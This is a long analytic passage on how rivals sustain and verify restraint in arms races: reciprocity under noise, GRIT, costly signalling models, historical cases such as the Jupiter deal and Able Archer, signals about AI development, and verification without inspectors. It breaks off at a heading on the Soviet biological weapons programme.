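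A serious weakness of tit for tat is that one accident can start a cycle of retaliation. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, stresses that reciprocity requires a state to be able to tell cooperation from defection. If A and B both play tit for tat and A cheats once by accident, B retaliates in the next round and they then take turns punishing each other. Their average payoff is 2.5 a round, instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. A second accident can tip them into constant racing. If each move has the same small chance of going wrong, then over a long enough game the average falls to 2.25, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins.

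One remedy is generosity, which means letting some violations pass. In Axelrod's game, a violation gains the cheater 2 points and the punishment takes away 3, so forgiving more than one violation in three makes cheating worthwhile even for a very patient opponent. Another remedy is contrition, which means accepting punishment for one's own mistake without hitting back. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to errors, and that contrition restores cooperation even faster when the others have adapted.

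### Evidence from arms races

Not all arms races are prisoner's dilemmas. Downs and Rocke point out that an arms race requires only that each side would rather see both build than cut its own forces alone. The two sides may or may not prefer mutual restraint to a race. If at least one doesn't, the game is called deadlock, and a conciliatory gesture is wasted on that side.

*Arms Races and Cooperation*, a 1985 article by Downs, Rocke and Randolph Siverson, considers how these preferences affect unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation. Unilateral action should work best against a frightened rival. If each side would rather exploit the other's restraint than match it, restraint has to be conditional, as in tacit bargaining. Negotiation helps most when a state can see what its rival is doing but doesn't understand why, since the rival can explain. It helps less against deliberate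 lying, because a government can lie in negotiations too. The article also considers problems of control, where a government's own forces break a limit its leaders meant to keep.

The article draws its examples from nineteenth- and twentieth-century arms races that did not end in war. Without examples that did, it is hard to judge how much any of the three strategies did to keep the peace.

Downs and Rocke later simulated tacit bargaining against three kinds of rival: one that matches the other side's last change, one that keeps building regardless, and one that reciprocates cautiously. Suppose A and B have each been adding ten missiles a year, and A cuts its increase to four. A cautious B would add seven the next year, halfway between A's four and its own previous ten. This may disappoint A, which may not be able to tell whether B is responding carefully or has run short of money.

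In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman tested whether the United States, the Soviet Union and China responded to one another in kind, using records of public events from the late 1940s to the 1980s, scored from hostile to friendly. They found that all three did, though each government's behaviour also depended a good deal on how it had been acting already. This is some of the best evidence that great powers answer cooperation with cooperation. However, the scores mix visits, speeches and trade deals with military moves, and returning a friendly speech is a much smaller concession than giving up a missile.

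### Graduated reciprocation

Tit for tat can preserve cooperation but can't start it. If two states are already racing and both play tit for tat, they will keep racing because each copies the other. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out that he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT.

A government using GRIT first announces that it intends to reduce tension. It then names a small step that its rival can verify, and takes that step on schedule whatever the rival does. It invites the rival to respond but doesn't demand any particular concession. It keeps taking small steps for a while even if the rival doesn't respond, and takes larger ones if the rival reciprocates. Throughout, it keeps enough force to retaliate and answers any attempt to exploit it with a limited response.

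In Axelrod's game, a player who holds back alone scores 1 point less per round than under mutual racing, while mutual restraint scores each player 2 points more. Ignoring discounting, two and a half rounds of mutual restraint would therefore make up for five rounds of unanswered restraint. The potential loss is much larger if holding back alone could mean military defeat, which is why Osgood wanted the early steps to be small.

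Svenn Lindskold and other psychologists tested parts of the method in the laboratory, mostly with students playing repeated games against an opponent that the experimenter controlled. Students, even those who had started out competitively, generally cooperated more with an opponent that announced cooperative moves and then made them than with one that copied their last move. The experiments support Osgood's idea that a concession works better when it is announced first and then carried out. They are much weaker evidence about governments, because the students played for small stakes, could see every move, and didn't have to persuade a suspicious parliament or general staff.

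### Israel's nuclear opacity

The 1969 understanding between the United States and Israel is one of the longest-lasting unwritten arrangements about nuclear weapons. By the late 1960s American officials believed that Israel either had the bomb or would soon be able to build it, and they wanted it to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. Its ambassador in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, argued in 1968 that a weapon had not been introduced if nobody had tested or announced it. American negotiators thought that having one would count as introducing it.

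Richard Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, discussed Israel's nuclear program alone at the White House in September 1969. No official record of their conversation is known, but historians such as Avner Cohen have reconstructed its result from other documents and from what the two governments did next. By their account, Israel would neither test nor declare a nuclear weapon, and the United States would end its inspection visits to the Dimona reactor and stop pressing Israel to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

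By Downs and Rocke's definition, this is only partly a case of tacit bargaining, since the two leaders talked. They were also friends rather than rivals, and Israel depended on American aircraft. The case is relevant because the two governments have since kept to the arrangement without publishing any terms, each because it expects the other to. The line they chose was also a focal point in Schelling's sense, since an announcement or an open test would be an unmistakable breach, whereas a small secret stockpile would have been hard to find even with regular visits.

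The arrangement limited what Israel revealed about its nuclear program but did not stop it from building weapons. Israel also had its own reasons to stay quiet, since an announcement might have pushed Arab states to seek the bomb or the Soviet Union to protect them. American restraint therefore does not fully explain Israel's silence.

The arrangement may also have lasted because a tacit limit can survive a suspected violation if neither side wants to know the answer. Ten years later, in September 1979, an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans that resembled a nuclear explosion. Many analysts have since suspected an Israeli test, though a White House panel concluded that it was probably something else. Either way, the Carter administration had little wish to establish that a friendly government had carried out a test.

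### When rivals misread each other

Rivals usually want to know what each other's actions mean, but they often get it wrong. If the United States buys more missile submarines to improve crisis stability, Moscow may see only a larger American arsenal. Experts disagree about which weapons are stabilising, and the answer can change within a year. Legislators, leaks and budget disputes also send signals that contradict a government's official line. Schelling thought it too much to expect a bureaucracy to maintain a coherent philosophy and convey it faithfully to a suspicious enemy.

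This is harder still because people tend to see their own side as more cooperative than it looks from outside. Downs and Rocke included such a bias in their simulations. They remark that a smaller bias would be historically naive and a larger one would make tacit bargaining almost impossible, so on their account it is barely workable at realistic levels of bias.

States can answer this objection by choosing acts that are hard to misread. A subtle message, such as a change in the mix of missiles, is much easier to misread than a complete halt that the other side can observe. States can also explain their acts in public. Schelling noted that a proposal can serve as a focal point even if the other side refuses to discuss it, as long as that side has heard it and offers no alternative. He also thought that a government would be more convincing abroad if it justified its budget at home on the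 same grounds.

Forgiveness also helps, but not with every mistake. A contrite state can accept punishment for a violation it knows it committed, but a state that has done nothing wrong has no violation to stop. It must either accept undeserved punishment or find a way to prove its innocence.

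## Signals: how restraint and threats become believable

A government facing a false accusation can say it is innocent, but a guilty government would say the same. Suppose country B thinks there is a one in three chance that country A only wants security, and a two in three chance that A would exploit B if it could. A then announces that it has no hostile plans. If both kinds of state would always announce this, B should still put the chance that A only wants security at one in three. If a security-seeking state would announce it nine times in ten and an exploiter only three times in ten, B should raise that chance to (1/3 × 0.9) / (1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3), or 60 per cent.

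Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it. People who want the same thing can still believe such statements. Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road can trust each other's signals, since neither wants a crash. Rivals have more reason to lie. A government gains by sounding determined when it would back down in a crisis, or peaceful when it is planning an attack.

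### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make their statements costly. A leader can tie his hands, which means arranging to face a penalty later if he breaks his word. Usually he does this by committing in public, so that voters will punish him for going back on it. He can also sink costs, which means spending something now that he won't get back whatever happens, for example by mobilising troops.

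Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he can prove that he won't pay it by showing the seller the bet. However, the seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet. A leader's public promise is similarly weak if he can persuade voters to accept his breaking it.

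Sunk costs don't change what a state will want to do later, because the money is gone whatever it does. They are informative only if some states would refuse to pay. A state that values a disputed province at 10 might spend 4 on a deployment to keep it, but a state that values it at 3 would not. Few signals are purely sunk costs. Mobilising troops costs money, but it also makes a war easier to win and embarrasses a leader who then backs down.

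Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two types of signal differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Varying these separately gives two more types. Instalment costs come later, whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of nuclear weapons at a base abroad. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender recovers some of them if it keeps its word. For example, a state that builds bomb shelters to show it will fight recovers part of the cost if it does fight, because fewer of its people die.

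### Reassurance: cheap enough for one state, too dear for another

These examples mostly concern threats. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) examines how a state can show that it does not want to attack. It finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are. The signal should carry a risk that a state seeking security would accept but a state seeking to exploit its rival would not.

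*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) restates Kydd's model with payoffs that allow a worked example. In each of two rounds, two states choose at the same time whether to hold back or build. A security-seeking state gets 2 if both hold back and 1 if it builds while the other holds back. For an exploiter, these two payoffs are swapped. Either kind of state gets 0 if both build and −1 if it alone holds back. The model multiplies first-round payoffs by α, which measures how much is at stake in the first round compared with the second.

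Suppose each side thinks there is a one-third chance that the other wants security, and would treat restraint in the first round as proof of it. Let α be 1. If a security-seeking state holds back, it gets 2 now and 2 later against another security-seeker, and −1 now and 0 later against an exploiter. Its expected payoff is (1/3)(4) − (2/3)(1), or 2/3. If the state builds, it gets 1 against a security-seeker, which then stops trusting it, and its expected payoff is only 1/3.

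An exploiter could pretend to be a security-seeker by holding back in the first round. It would gain 1 now and 2 later if the other state is a trusting security-seeker, but lose 1 if the other state is also an exploiter. Its expected payoff from pretending is therefore (1/3)(3) − (2/3)(1) = 1/3, compared with 2/3 from building at once. So the exploiter builds, the security-seeker holds back, and the first round reveals each state's type.

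The table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger first steps.

| Stakes of the first step (α) | Security-seeker: hold back / build | Exploiter: hold back / build | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 / 0.07 | 0.60 / 0.13 | Both want to hold back, so restraint proves nothing |
| 1 | 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.67 | Only the security-seeker holds back |
| 3 | 0.67 / 1.00 | −0.33 / 2.00 | Neither dares to hold back |

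When the initial level of trust, *t*, is below one half, the signal works if α lies between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). With *t* at one third, α can be anything from 2/3 to 2. Kydd concluded that a suitable first step exists however little the two sides trust each other. That is true in this model, but the range gets very narrow as trust falls. With *t* at 0.1, it runs only from 0.2 to 0.25, and real governments can't measure stakes that finely.

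The result also depends on how much an exploiter could gain later, because a larger gain gives it more reason to behave well at first. Suppose that an exploiter gains *H* instead of 2 by cheating a trusting rival in the second round. It will then imitate any first step with stakes below *tH*. If *t* is one third and *H* is more than 6, it will imitate every step that a security-seeking state would risk, so its rival can no longer tell the two apart by their restraint in the first round.

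### How people read costly signals

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. The experimenters told players their own type and the chance that their partner was a security-seeker, and varied α from 0.2 to 2. As Kydd's theory predicts, pairs of security-seekers cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Restraint also became more informative as those stakes rose. Security-seekers made up less than 60 per cent of the players who held back at the lowest stakes, and nearly 85 per cent at the highest.

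But distrust prevented more cooperation than the theory predicts. When the chance of meeting a security-seeker was one third, 60 to 80 per cent of the pairs in which both players wanted to cooperate failed to do so, even at intermediate stakes. Governments have more time and better advice than these students, but also far more to lose.

Politicians seem to respond to costly signals of resolve. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, and on the Israeli public. Both groups saw a state as more resolved when it tied its hands or sank costs. The politicians varied a good deal in how much they believed the signals, depending on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. A signal that convinces one defence minister may therefore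 not convince the next. The experiment didn't test whether the same politicians would believe a signal of restraint.

Senders may also overestimate the effect of their signals. In three experiments in *Are Costly Signals More Credible* (Quek 2016), players with high resolve were more likely to sink costs, but receivers did not back down as the senders expected. Quek's later experiments suggest that low costs often add no credibility. Sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs made signals more credible only when the costs were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low.

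### Resolve and restraint

Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that restraint is usually harder to signal than resolve. A leader who publicly threatens to fight, and means it, loses nothing by making the threat, but one who sincerely gives up weapons may leave the country exposed to a third state. Voters may also punish a leader who backs down from a threat, while hawkish voters have little reason to object when a leader breaks a promise of restraint to an enemy.

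Changes in power make this worse. If a rising state is willing to fight while it is weak, it will probably be even more willing once it is strong. Restraint by a weak state is much less informative, because the state may only be waiting until it is stronger. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, which mostly cooperated with American-led institutions. China would have had good reason to cooperate even if it planned to overturn those institutions later, so American observers couldn't tell whether it had such plans.

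Signals of resolve and restraint can also undermine each other, because a threat fails if the rival doubts that it will be left alone if it complies. A state that moves bombers closer to the border looks readier to fight, but it could also attack with less warning, so its promise of restraint becomes harder to believe. Sending the bombers home makes the promise more believable and the threat less so. To coerce a rival, a state therefore has to seem both willing to fight over the disputed issue and satisfied if it gets its way.

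### Kennedy's speech and the test halt

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, John F. Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude towards the Soviet Union. He also announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Moscow eased its jamming of Western broadcasts. Khrushchev told the American envoy Averell Harriman that it was the best speech by a president since Roosevelt. In July he accepted a test ban that did not cover underground tests, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

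The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later treated these events as a real-world trial of the gradual, announced concessions Osgood had proposed. They fit the method quite well, but the United States gave up little by halting its tests. It had finished a long series of atmospheric tests the previous November and had little need to start another at once. Mikhail Gorbachev gave up more with his halt of 1985, since he kept it up while the Americans went on testing. Kennedy's risk was mainly political, because he had told voters that peace with Moscow was possible and had promised not to be the first to resume. Khrushchev had agreed to test ban talks before the speech, and his quarrel with China gave him another reason to improve relations with Washington. The speech probably helped persuade him to accept the treaty, but it can't be the whole explanation.

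### The secret removal of the Jupiters

During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had 15 Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey, within range of Soviet cities. On 27 October 1962 Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the missiles would be gone within four or five months, but that Moscow had to keep the arrangement secret. The next day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw his missiles from Cuba. The Jupiters left Turkey by the end of April 1963.

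Because the promise to remove US missiles from Turkey was secret, the Kennedys could not tie their hands by making it in public. Khrushchev believed it partly because he was under pressure to settle quickly. If the Kennedys broke it, he could also embarrass them by revealing the deal. By Dobrynin's account, Robert Kennedy refused to put the promise in writing because a document might one day ruin his political career. The promise was also easy to check, since Soviet intelligence could see whether the missiles had gone.

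Schelling explained in 1956 that both sides in a negotiation may prefer secrecy, because if each promises its public that it won't concede, neither can move and the talks fail. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson describes rivals who keep each other's secrets to stop a war from spreading. Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over Korea. Washington knew this from intercepted radio traffic but kept quiet, partly because an angry public might have demanded a wider war. Carson argues that trying to hide an intervention can show a rival that a state wants to keep the war limited.

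Secrecy also has drawbacks. American officials denied the Jupiter deal to Congress and to their allies, and the public learned little about it until the late 1980s. Meanwhile, many people concluded that Kennedy had won by refusing to give anything up, which is a dangerous lesson for the next crisis. Khrushchev couldn't show his colleagues all that he had gained, and they held Cuba against him when they removed him in 1964. A secret promise may also fail to bind later leaders who have never heard of it.

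### Nixon's secret alert

In October 1969 Richard Nixon wanted the Soviet Union to press North Vietnam into a settlement. To make Moscow fear he might do something reckless, he ordered American forces worldwide to raise their readiness in a way that Soviet intelligence would notice but the public would not. The alert ended with B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons on long patrols over the Arctic. Most of the American commanders involved did not know its purpose.

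Soviet intelligence very probably detected at least some of this activity, but historians have found no sign that it changed Soviet policy on Vietnam, and Hanoi conceded nothing. Nixon gave no explanation tying the alert to Vietnam, and the Soviet Union and China were close to war that month, so Soviet officers could easily have connected the alert with that crisis instead. Nixon had paid for fuel and accepted some risk of an accident, but he hadn't committed himself to anything. A public ultimatum would have been clearer, but it would have enraged the American anti-war movement, which held its largest protests so far that month.

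### Able Archer

NATO did not intend its Able Archer exercise of November 1983 as a signal. For five days, headquarters staff practised the move from conventional to nuclear war, using new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad, and the KGB had spent two years looking for signs of a surprise attack. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. An American general, Leonard Perroots, noticed unusual Soviet activity and advised against raising the alert level of American forces.

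Historians still disagree about how much NATO's 1983 Able Archer exercise alarmed Moscow. A 1990 review by the president's intelligence advisers, released in 2015, concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations on a hair trigger. An American intelligence estimate of 1984 had judged that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles, who used Warsaw Pact records for *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), also concludes that they knew it was an exercise. Much of the case for panic rests on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain and knew what the KGB had asked its London station to report, but not what the Politburo believed. There is good evidence that some units went on precautionary alert, but little that the leadership expected an attack.

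The episode did affect Ronald Reagan. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of an attack that someone should tell them nobody in Washington intended one. In January 1984 he gave a much more conciliatory speech, though he had other reasons to soften his tone, including an election that year. Still, it makes sense for a state to reassure a rival mainly when it has private evidence of danger. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models this choice and finds that when reassurance has a moderate downside for the state offering it, well-meaning states offer it only after alarming private signals, and even then only sometimes.

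### Costly signals about AI

In October 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Decoding Intentions*, the first full application of these ideas to AI. The paper sorts possible signals about AI into Quek's four types and studies military AI, "democratic AI" that respects rights and privacy, and companies' release of large language models. States and companies have since used some types of signal much more than others.

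| Type | Examples for AI from CSET | Use since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public promises to test models | Common: declarations on military AI and safety pledges by companies |
| Sunk costs | Licensing and registration rules, testing facilities | Some: reporting rules for large models, and British and American testing institutes |
| Instalment costs | Continuing verification, accounting for AI chips in data centres | Little: no government is known to let a rival check its chips this way |
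| Reducible costs | More interpretable models, work on standards | Some: companies fund research on how their models work |

The signals that states and companies have used most are also the easiest to reverse. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered companies to report on the training of their largest models, and Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Companies' research on interpretability lasts longer, but they want it for their own products, so it gives a foreign government little evidence of restraint. Owen Daniels discussed Biden's order and the need for clear signals about AI in CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023), which also warns that a company's motives may differ from those of its home state. A foreign government may therefore misread a company's decision as national policy.

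Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the four types to a harder problem. If the United States seemed about to build AI powerful enough to threaten other states' survival, it would need to convince them, before they attacked to stop it, that it wouldn't use the AI that way. Sunk and instalment costs wouldn't help, because an aggressive United States would bear them too. It would gain even more than a restrained one from avoiding an attack, since it could then dominate its rivals. The same difficulty arises in Kydd's model when *H* is very large.

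Tied hands would be weak as well. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if they thought they had benefited, and other states might no longer be strong enough to punish anyone. Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow and get them back only if it kept its word, though the assets would have to be worth more than dominance. Leaders also change, and so do their aims once they have more power. China might believe the current president is sincere and still worry about the next one.

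That is the worst case, in which everyone knows that the United States will gain overwhelming power. A real rival would probably doubt that AI could provide that power, or that the United States would use it that way. Patell and Guest argue that several imperfect measures together might then be enough, since they would only have to make a preventive attack look like the worse option. The measures might only have to work for a time if the rival expected to catch up.

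## Checking a rival without inspectors

Khrushchev could believe Robert Kennedy's promise about the Jupiters partly because Soviet intelligence could see whether the missiles had left Turkey. Most limits on weapons are meant to last for years, so each side has to keep checking. Rivals that don't admit inspectors have to rely on spies and on national technical means (a state's own satellites, seismometers and other sensors). Washington and Moscow now do this for their long-range nuclear forces, which they no longer let each other inspect.

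### How much checking is enough

No government can be certain that a rival has hidden nothing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the usual American standard is that the United States should be able to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat.

Suppose a rival secretly builds ten extra missiles a year, 100 extra would be dangerous, and a response takes four years. The rival needs ten years to become dangerous, so the other side can take up to six years to become sure enough to act (the detection lag). If the rival needed only 18 months and a response took two years, even immediate detection would come too late.

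Small violations matter much less. *SALT II*, a paper the CIA has since released on verifying the 1979 treaty, warns against equating adequate verification with catching the slightest breach, since the aim is to protect the country and the substance of the agreement rather than to win legal points. Perry (1977), in *The Faces of Verification*, described two kinds of agreement that need no verification: those between states that trust each other, and those where violations would be obvious or unimportant.

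### What each source can and cannot see

Satellite photographs are useful for finding large things that stay outdoors and take a long time to build, such as missile silos and shipyards. From 1960 to 1972 the United States searched wide areas with CORONA satellites, and from 1963 it took closer pictures with GAMBIT satellites. But satellites can't photograph what is under a roof. In July 1962 Khrushchev told the American ambassador that Soviet satellite pictures showed factories but not what they produced. In a history for The Space Review, Dwayne Day finds signs that by the early 1970s American officials were overestimating what satellites could do for arms control, while the people who ran the satellites worried about their limits.

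Seismometers can detect underground nuclear tests. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, whereas in most earthquakes rock slips along a fault, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. Small explosions are harder to identify, and a state can muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. When the United States tried this in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966, the signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid salt. Seismometers also can't detect a bomb that hasn't been tested.

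Air sampling detected the first Soviet nuclear test. On 3 September 1949, five days after the explosion, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive debris. The CIA had thought 1953 the most likely year for a Soviet bomb, and the sample provided proof of one only after the test. Air sampling can also miss a well-sealed underground test, which may release too little gas to detect.

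Intercepted signals can show how well a weapon works. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements to its engineers, and a foreign listener can use them to estimate how heavy a payload the missile can carry. The Soviet Union encrypted more of this data in the 1970s, and the United States lost important listening posts in Iran after the 1979 revolution. Intercepted conversations can also reveal plans, but only if officials discuss them on a channel the listener can tap.

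Spies and defectors can report what happens inside a building and what it is for, but getting a defector takes luck. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. Defectors can also lie. An Iraqi in Germany, codenamed Curveball, made up the mobile biological weapons laboratories that US Secretary of State Colin Powell described to the United Nations in 2003.

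These sources work best when states combine them to track weapons that must pass through several visible stages. A long-range missile needs a factory, test flights and somewhere to launch from, and a state would have trouble hiding all three.

### How Moscow came to tolerate spy satellites

Aircraft and satellites can take similar photographs, but the Soviet Union treated them differently. For years it protested against flights by the American U-2 spy plane, and on 1 May 1960 it shot one down and captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers. At the Paris summit later that month, the French president, Charles de Gaulle, pointed out that Soviet satellites were crossing France without permission. *From U-2 to CORONA* (Sislin and Caddell, 2017) quotes Khrushchev's reply that only a craft "with a man in it" concerned him.

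The Soviet Union had helped create this problem for itself. In 1957 it had sent Sputnik over other countries without their permission, and Eisenhower's officials were privately pleased with the precedent. CORONA returned its first pictures of the Soviet Union on 19 August 1960, the day a Soviet court sentenced Powers, and Moscow did not protest.

At first, the Soviet Union had little choice but to tolerate American reconnaissance satellites. In a 1960 estimate, *Probable Reactions to U.S. Reconnaissance Satellite Programs*, American intelligence analysts judged that the Soviets might need two weeks to find an unannounced satellite and could not destroy one before about 1963. They also thought Moscow would probably not press the issue until it could shoot a satellite down or prove its purpose, as long as Washington didn't officially admit to spying from space.

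In public, the Soviet Union kept asking for a ban on spying from satellites. A paper released by the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, describes a Soviet draft at the United Nations that would have let countries keep any spacecraft they found carrying spying equipment instead of returning it. Soviet diplomats were still seeking a ban in September 1963, but that December they accepted a declaration on the use of outer space that did not include one.

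By then the Soviet Union had its own spy satellites. In July 1963 Khrushchev told the Belgian statesman Paul-Henri Spaak that these satellites could photograph the whole United States, and that he assumed the Americans were doing the same to him. *Possible Disclosure of Satellite Reconnaissance* (1964), a memorandum to senior officials in Washington, concluded that Moscow was prepared to tolerate American satellites for the moment, partly because it had no feasible way to stop them. Sislin and Caddell say that neither side protested much by 1962, but given the Soviet demands of 1963, the end of 1963 is a better date for Moscow's acceptance.

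Early on, the Soviet Union tolerated American spy satellites mostly because it couldn't stop them, rather than because of a tacit understanding. But by 1964 the United States had nuclear-armed missiles that could attack satellites, and in 1968 the Soviet Union began testing a satellite that could destroy others. Neither side disabled the other's satellites, though each could then have disabled some and could expect the same in return. No US president officially acknowledged photographing other countries from space until 1978.

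This tolerance made other limits possible. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, but it wanted inspections, which the Soviet Union refused and some American officials privately didn't want either. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos well enough for the two governments to limit them without inspectors. The Soviet Union had also caught up in missiles, which also helped the later talks succeed. The interim agreement, part of *SALT I* (1972), put into writing and extended what the two governments had been doing for years. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately hide weapons from them.

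### What an alarm is worth

Intelligence about a rival is often ambiguous. Suppose country A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that country B is breaking a limit. A's intelligence services raise an alarm 70 per cent of the time if B is cheating and 5 per cent of the time if it isn't. In 1,000 such situations, we would expect the following:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B cheats** | 70 | 30 | 100 |
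| **B complies** | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| **Total** | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

Of the 115 alarms, 70 are real, so an alarm raises the probability of cheating from 10 per cent to about 61 per cent. If there is no alarm, the probability falls to 30/885, or about 3 per cent. These results depend heavily on A's initial estimate. The same alarm would bring an official who began at 1 per cent only to 12 per cent, and one who began at 50 per cent to 93 per cent. The two officials could therefore disagree about what to do even if they interpreted the evidence in the same way.

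How A should respond to a 61 per cent chance of a violation depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If ignoring a real violation does harm *L* and responding to a false alarm does harm *C*, A should respond when 0.61*L* is greater than 0.39*C*, or when *C* is less than about 1.6 times *L*. Asking B for an explanation or moving a satellite to look again does very little harm, so A should do both. Bombing a legitimate factory could start a war, so 61 per cent is far too low for that unless waiting would be nearly as disastrous.

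Checking a second source also helps a lot. If another source with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the probability rises to about 96 per cent, and if it raises no alarm, the probability falls to 33 per cent. These figures assume that the two sources fail for different reasons, so another photograph of the same roof would add little.

A also needs to avoid abandoning restraint too quickly. If the false alarm rate is 5 per cent a year, a rival that never cheats still has a 40 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm in ten years. A government that ended all restraint at the first alarm would end many arrangements that were working. At 61 per cent, a sensible middle course is to raise the matter privately and keep observing the limit, while preparing to respond faster if a second alarm came.

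Critics of arms control fear that governments will follow only the first half of this advice. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, complains that the United States typically hesitates to call out violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. In a paper for Deep Cuts, an arms control project, the former American negotiator Edward Ifft also writes that the response to violations is probably the weakest part of verification. A government may also stay silent because presenting its evidence could show the rival how to hide better next time.

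In 1983, US satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of the violation but stayed in the treaty. In 1989, the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States could tolerate a six-year wait because the radar alone gave the Soviet Union little military advantage, but it could not have waited that long over a violation that could decide a war.

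### The transparency-security trade-off

If better information would make restraint safer, why don't rivals just let inspectors in? Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections that are thorough enough to catch cheating can also help the inspecting side to attack. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Arming is expensive, so both sides would be better off with a limit that both observed.
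2. A state tempted to cheat will comply only if it is likely enough to be caught.
3. If the other side can't watch well enough from outside, it needs inspectors or other help.
4. Inspectors may also learn where the state is weak, which would help their own side in a war or an arms race.
5. The inspecting side can't credibly promise not to use what it learns.

A deal needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Suppose a secret programme costs 0.5 each period and has a 10 per cent chance of success, which would be worth 20. The expected net gain from cheating is 0.1 × 20 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the cheater would lose benefits worth 3 when exposed, deterrence requires at least a 50 per cent chance of exposure. Success would reveal the programme 10 per cent of the time, so monitoring must catch about 44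 per cent of the remaining cases (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.44 ≈ 0.5).

Suppose inspections thorough enough to catch more than 60 per cent of these cases would make an attack attractive. Any detection rate between 44 and 60 per cent would then support a deal. If success were worth 30 instead of 20, monitoring would have to catch about 81 per cent, which is above the 60 per cent limit, so no rate would satisfy both sides.

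One of Coe and Vaynman's examples is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the presidential palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work. Inspecting either would have revealed his security arrangements to the United States, which was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

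Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies could easily see a battleship under construction, whereas a factory making civilian aircraft could soon switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections for any limits on land and air forces. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

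The trade-off can also become milder. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. They signed the treaty in 1987.

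This explanation fits the three cases well, but it may not account for so much. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) shows that states also negotiate to gain an advantage, so talks can fail because each side wants limits that favour it. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state seeking superiority should prefer to get it cheaply. That is true, but its rival still has to agree to be inferior. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) thinks we should ask why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how they could enforce a deal.

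The Iraqi case also doesn't fit the model neatly. In the model, each side knows what the other stands to lose from inspections, but Coe and Vaynman say Washington largely failed to see how much Saddam feared inspections. They also believe full inspections would have prevented the 2003 war. This is doubtful, since removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and some officials wanted to do it whether or not he had weapons of mass destruction.

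### The Soviet biological weapons programme

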